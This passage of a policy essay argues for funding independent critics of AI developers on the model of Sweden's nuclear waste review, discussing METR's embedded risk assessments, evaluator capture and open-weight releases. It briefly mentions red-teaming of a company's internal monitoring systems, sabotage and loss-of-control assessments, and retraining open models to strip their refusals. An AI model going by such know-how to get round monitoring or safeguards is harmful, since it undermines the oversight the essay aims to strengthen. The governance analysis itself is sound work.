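Developers have shown that they can share more than they publish. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, apart from what it noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR's embedded team at Anthropic works apart from its colleagues, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot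 see its work.

Outsiders with access can also make a company more secure. METR reported that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

Even with confidentiality agreements, secrecy limits who can check the evidence. Szakálos and the other KTH researchers could challenge SKB because they could read its reports and repeat its experiments, and MKG could pass on their results to anyone. A small team cleared to see confidential evidence cannot share it with an outsider who happens to know the answer. A levy could therefore pay for both cleared evaluators, who would check the confidential evidence, and critics, who would dispute the published argument. The evaluators would have the right to say, as Apollo does, where a redaction weakens a conclusion, so that the critics would know which conclusions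 to question.

### Few decisions to intervene in

The most serious objection to copying Sweden is that an AI developer may release several models in a year without asking anyone for permission, whereas MKG could aim its work at a consultation, a court hearing and a government decision. MKG's influence depended on these formal steps as much as on its funding. Without the Land and Environment Court, SKB could have answered the questions about copper whenever it liked.

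Anthropic sent METR a revised version of its sabotage report on 3 March, while METR was reviewing it, and METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match. METR had no legal power to demand this. The episode suggests that even when no licence is at stake, a company that publishes a safety argument will sometimes correct it, at least when it has invited the reviewer.

The board committees in the White House accord could also respond to outside critics. A company could publish its compliance report, accept comments for a month and have the committee reply to the main ones before approving the report. This would cost little, but a board works for the company, and a committee that ignored the critics would risk only bad publicity.

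Instead of licensing every model, a legislature could require developers to publish a safety case before a few specified steps, such as releasing a model above a certain level of ability or letting it do research with little supervision. A regulator would then have to state in writing how it had dealt with the critics' main objections. If a government is unwilling to create even that duty, paying critics would still make public debate better informed, but it would be wrong to expect the results that MKG got when a court heard its objections.

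### Capture by whoever pays

A reviewer who needs the company's money, data or goodwill has reason to soften their criticism. AI developers choose their evaluators, set most of the terms and can decline to renew the arrangement. OpenAI has also made some of its employees nervous about talking to outsiders. In October it dismissed three for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they thought the real reason was how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and the public evidence does not settle it.

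If a grants office distributed the money from a levy, developers could not reward friendly evaluators or withhold funds from hostile ones, and groups like METR would depend less on a few donors. But the levy would not give evaluators access to models. METR already takes no payment from developers, yet it can study an unreleased model at OpenAI only within the single training run and the arrangements that the two have agreed. For Sweden's separation of payer and recipient to make much difference in AI, the law would also have to give qualified critics a right to the evidence.

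The state can also capture critics, or lose interest in them, as Sweden did after it had granted the licence. Donald Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", so an American grants office might not reliably support their critics at the moment. To guard against these risks, a law could fix the levy for ten years, give the grants office its own board, and guarantee that support continues for as long as a developer operates its most capable models. It should also keep private donations legal and encourage them, so that critics who anger one funder still have another.

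### Open weights and the sealed repository

An AI developer can usually undo a release by taking the model offline, changing its instructions or blocking a dangerous use. In an open-weight release, however, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained system, for anyone to download. After that, it cannot recall the copies or control what people do with them.

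Publishing a model's weights is the closest AI comes to sealing a repository. SKB can take out a canister until final closure, but afterwards safety will depend on what the designers got right in advance. Similarly, if a developer missed a dangerous ability in testing, it can warn people and publish a better model, but the old one stays in circulation. The argument for outside criticism is therefore strongest just before the release, when a mistake is still easy to correct.

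The comparison between a sealed repository and open weights fails in several ways, some of which make open weights look worse. A sealed repository stays in one place under rock, and its barriers stay intact unless natural processes or deliberate digging break them. An open model can have thousands of copies, and the people who hold them can retrain the model to remove its refusals to help with crime. A future society with enough money and a good enough reason could also dig up the canisters, whereas no one could retrieve every copy of a model.

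Other differences favour openness. Any competent researcher can study an open model without asking the company, whereas a canister is hard to check once the tunnel is full. An open letter that the programmer Willison quotes on his blog argues that open weights let many people examine a model, find its vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, while closed systems can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. METR's work supports part of this argument. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* records no company involvement in the assessments of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and a later group of DeepSeek and Qwen models, all from Chinese developers that publish weights. It lists the assessments of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships.

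Evidence also arrives much faster for open models. People start misusing or improving one within days of its release, whereas a leak at Forsmark might take thousands of years to reach the surface. Society can learn from one release before the next, provided the first does no irreparable harm. Publishing weights also lets other people build on the model, a benefit that sealing a tunnel lacks.

A rule modelled on Sweden's could allow open-weight releases but require the developer to publish its safety case some weeks in advance, give funded critics access to the model during that time, and answer their objections in writing before releasing the weights. The critics should test versions with the safeguards removed, because some users will run the model that way. A short notice period would probably be enough for a model no more capable than those already public. A much more capable model would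 require a longer wait, during which the developer could offer it through its own servers and still be able to switch it off.
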